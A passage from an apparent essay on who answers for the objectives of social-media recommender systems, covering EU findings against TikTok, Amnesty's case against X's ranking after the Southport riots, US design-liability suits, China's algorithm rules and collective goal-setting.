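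TikTok called the EU's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports both sides, since persistently tapping "Not Interested" worked, but the unwanted videos later returned for some accounts.

All these findings are preliminary. TikTok and Meta can see the files and reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation more than two years before the November findings and has not yet fined the company. Stokel-Walker (2026) cites Isola's estimate in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that in earlier cases the process after such findings took a year or more. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the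 EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that other very large platforms with similar feeds will have to take notice if the November findings stand.

Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* for binding rules across the whole industry. She prefers rules to standards, in Kaminski and Urban's terms. A rule such as "no ranking by viewing time" is quicker to enforce than the duty in Article 35 but easier to get around. Each Article 35 case takes years, and by then the company may have replaced the system in dispute. X, for example, changed its weights several times in 2026.

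### Amnesty's case against X

Amnesty International has tried to hold X responsible for its recommender's goal without going to court. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum-seeker spread online, and riots followed in several towns. Amnesty's *UK* (2025), a technical analysis of the recommender, argues that the platform's design contributed to the harm.

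Amnesty's analysis relies on the code and weights that Twitter released in 2023, which favoured replies over likes and boosted paying subscribers. Separate filters covered posts that broke the rules, but Amnesty found nothing in the ranking that checked a post for potential harm before promoting it. Amnesty then looked at 292 posts and reposts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson from six days in August. About 15% passed a million views, more than his 900,000 followers alone could account for.

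Amnesty's case is strongest on what X failed to do. X did not reply to a letter from Amnesty asking whether it had assessed the risks of its policy changes, whether it had slowed the false name's spread, and whether the weights had changed since 2023. The case is weaker on causation, because Amnesty accepts that resharing and heightened interest during a crisis could also have raised the views, and that nobody outside X can reconstruct how the system ranked posts that week. Amnesty's claim that the penalty for reports takes effect only after users have reported a post is partly wrong, because the formula uses the *predicted* chance of a report.

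Amnesty bases its complaint on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company that contributes to harm should stop and help to repair it. The principles are not binding law. Amnesty also notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can't punish X for conduct in 2024, although it can ask for information about that conduct under the newer Online Safety Act. So although Amnesty proposed remedies, including independent audits and compensation for the affected communities, no body had to respond to its complaint.

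### Courts in the United States and rules in China

American law has no general counterpart to Articles 34 and 35, and Americans mostly contest feeds by suing for damages. Section 230 of a 1996 statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs challenge the product's design instead. Duffy reports that in 2026 two juries found that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases about many of the features the Commission criticised. TikTok avoided a trial in September by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to restrict teenagers' use, according to AFP.

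These suits can uncover the company's aim, which most other methods cannot. Before a trial, each side can force the other to hand over internal messages and can question its staff under oath. This evidence can help show whether the company managed an effect or caused it by accident. But someone must first suffer a serious injury, or a state must act on people's behalf, so a person who only lost an evening would not find a lawyer to take the case.

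Platforms may also lose legal immunity for what they recommend. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a video of a choking "challenge", a federal appeals court held that the selection was TikTok's own expression. Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content, therefore did not cover it. If a ranking is the company's speech, the company may be liable for it, but a legislature will also find it harder to require a different ranking, because the Constitution protects free speech.

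China directly prescribes the goals of recommendation algorithms. Its rules, in force since March 2022, forbid systems that lead users into addiction, entitle people to switch personalisation off, and require providers to uphold "mainstream" values. On paper, users are better protected in China than in California, but the state also decides what counts as mainstream, and people have little chance of contesting that.

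### Setting goals collectively

If individuals can seldom challenge a system's goal, people might choose the goal together beforehand. Public broadcasting is an early example. The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, and Ofcom regulates how it does so. A listener who complains that the BBC's recommender offers her only quiz shows can therefore cite a published purpose, while users of a commercial feed have no such text to cite.

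The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied recommenders at the BBC and other public broadcasters in *Inform, educate, entertain… and recommend?* (2022). One problem it describes is that public-service values are hard to turn into numbers. A broadcaster can't count how well informed a viewer is the way it counts completed programmes. If it falls back on clicks, the objective written into its recommender is engagement, while its declared aim is still public service, so people need to be able to check the objective against the aim.

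Citizens' panels could set goals for private systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI assistant, then trained an experimental model on the result. People's choices became a written training target, but the experiment did not show that the model had learned them as its goals, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use them in its products. A panel might also prefer what sounds respectable, as Kim and colleagues' participants may have done when they designed feeds for an invented person.

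From 2009, Facebook let its users vote directly on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in 2012, 88% of some 670,000 voters opposed a package of changes that would end these votes. Facebook adopted the changes anyway, because turnout was less than 0.1% of its billion users.

When Twitter, now X, published its code in 2023, it invited anyone to report problems and propose changes. A proposal to cut the weight on replies, for example, would be public and would precisely address the written objective, which most complaints do not do. But Twitter did not commit to answering proposals or explaining why it refused them. The process is therefore a more technical form of feedback that the company may ignore, and only people who can write code can use it.

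A randomly chosen panel would avoid several of these faults if it could see the system's measured effects and the company had to give reasons for its replies to the panel. The company would still choose the system's objective. No large platform has yet made a binding commitment to such an arrangement.

### Who answers for a goal that nobody chose

Cristianini and colleagues leave open who is responsible for the behaviour of a system made of software and its users. They ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to prevent the spread of fake news "on a system that they cannot steer". They also quote Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that automation can leave designers without an understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions. If a platform demotes accident clips and uploaders post street fights instead, no engineer wanted that result, no uploader controls it, and each viewer contributed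 only a few seconds of watching.

A company can be responsible for its system's effects even when it would be unfair to blame an engineer who could not have foreseen them. The owner of a dog that bites a child has to pay even if he trained it well, because he chose to keep it and could have put it on a lead. The company likewise chooses to run the system, earns money from it, holds the measurements, and can change the weights or switch the ranking off. Facebook did not choose to spread divisive posts, but it could cut the weight on reshares once its staff had noticed the effect.

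Cristianini and colleagues are right that the company's control is incomplete. It can't dictate what people will film next, and it may not know in advance what a new weight will do. It therefore makes sense to ask for monitoring and correction rather than a guaranteed result, as Articles 34 and 35 do. The company is still responsible, because it can limit its use of a system it can't fully control. Cristianini and colleagues also ask whether it is reasonable to let such an agent operate at all.

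The others involved should be held less responsible. An uploader who stages a fight is responsible for the fight, and an advertiser for paying to appear beside it. A viewer who stares at an accident couldn't be expected to know that this counts as asking for more. Holding the system itself responsible would help nobody, since it can't pay compensation or explain itself to a court.
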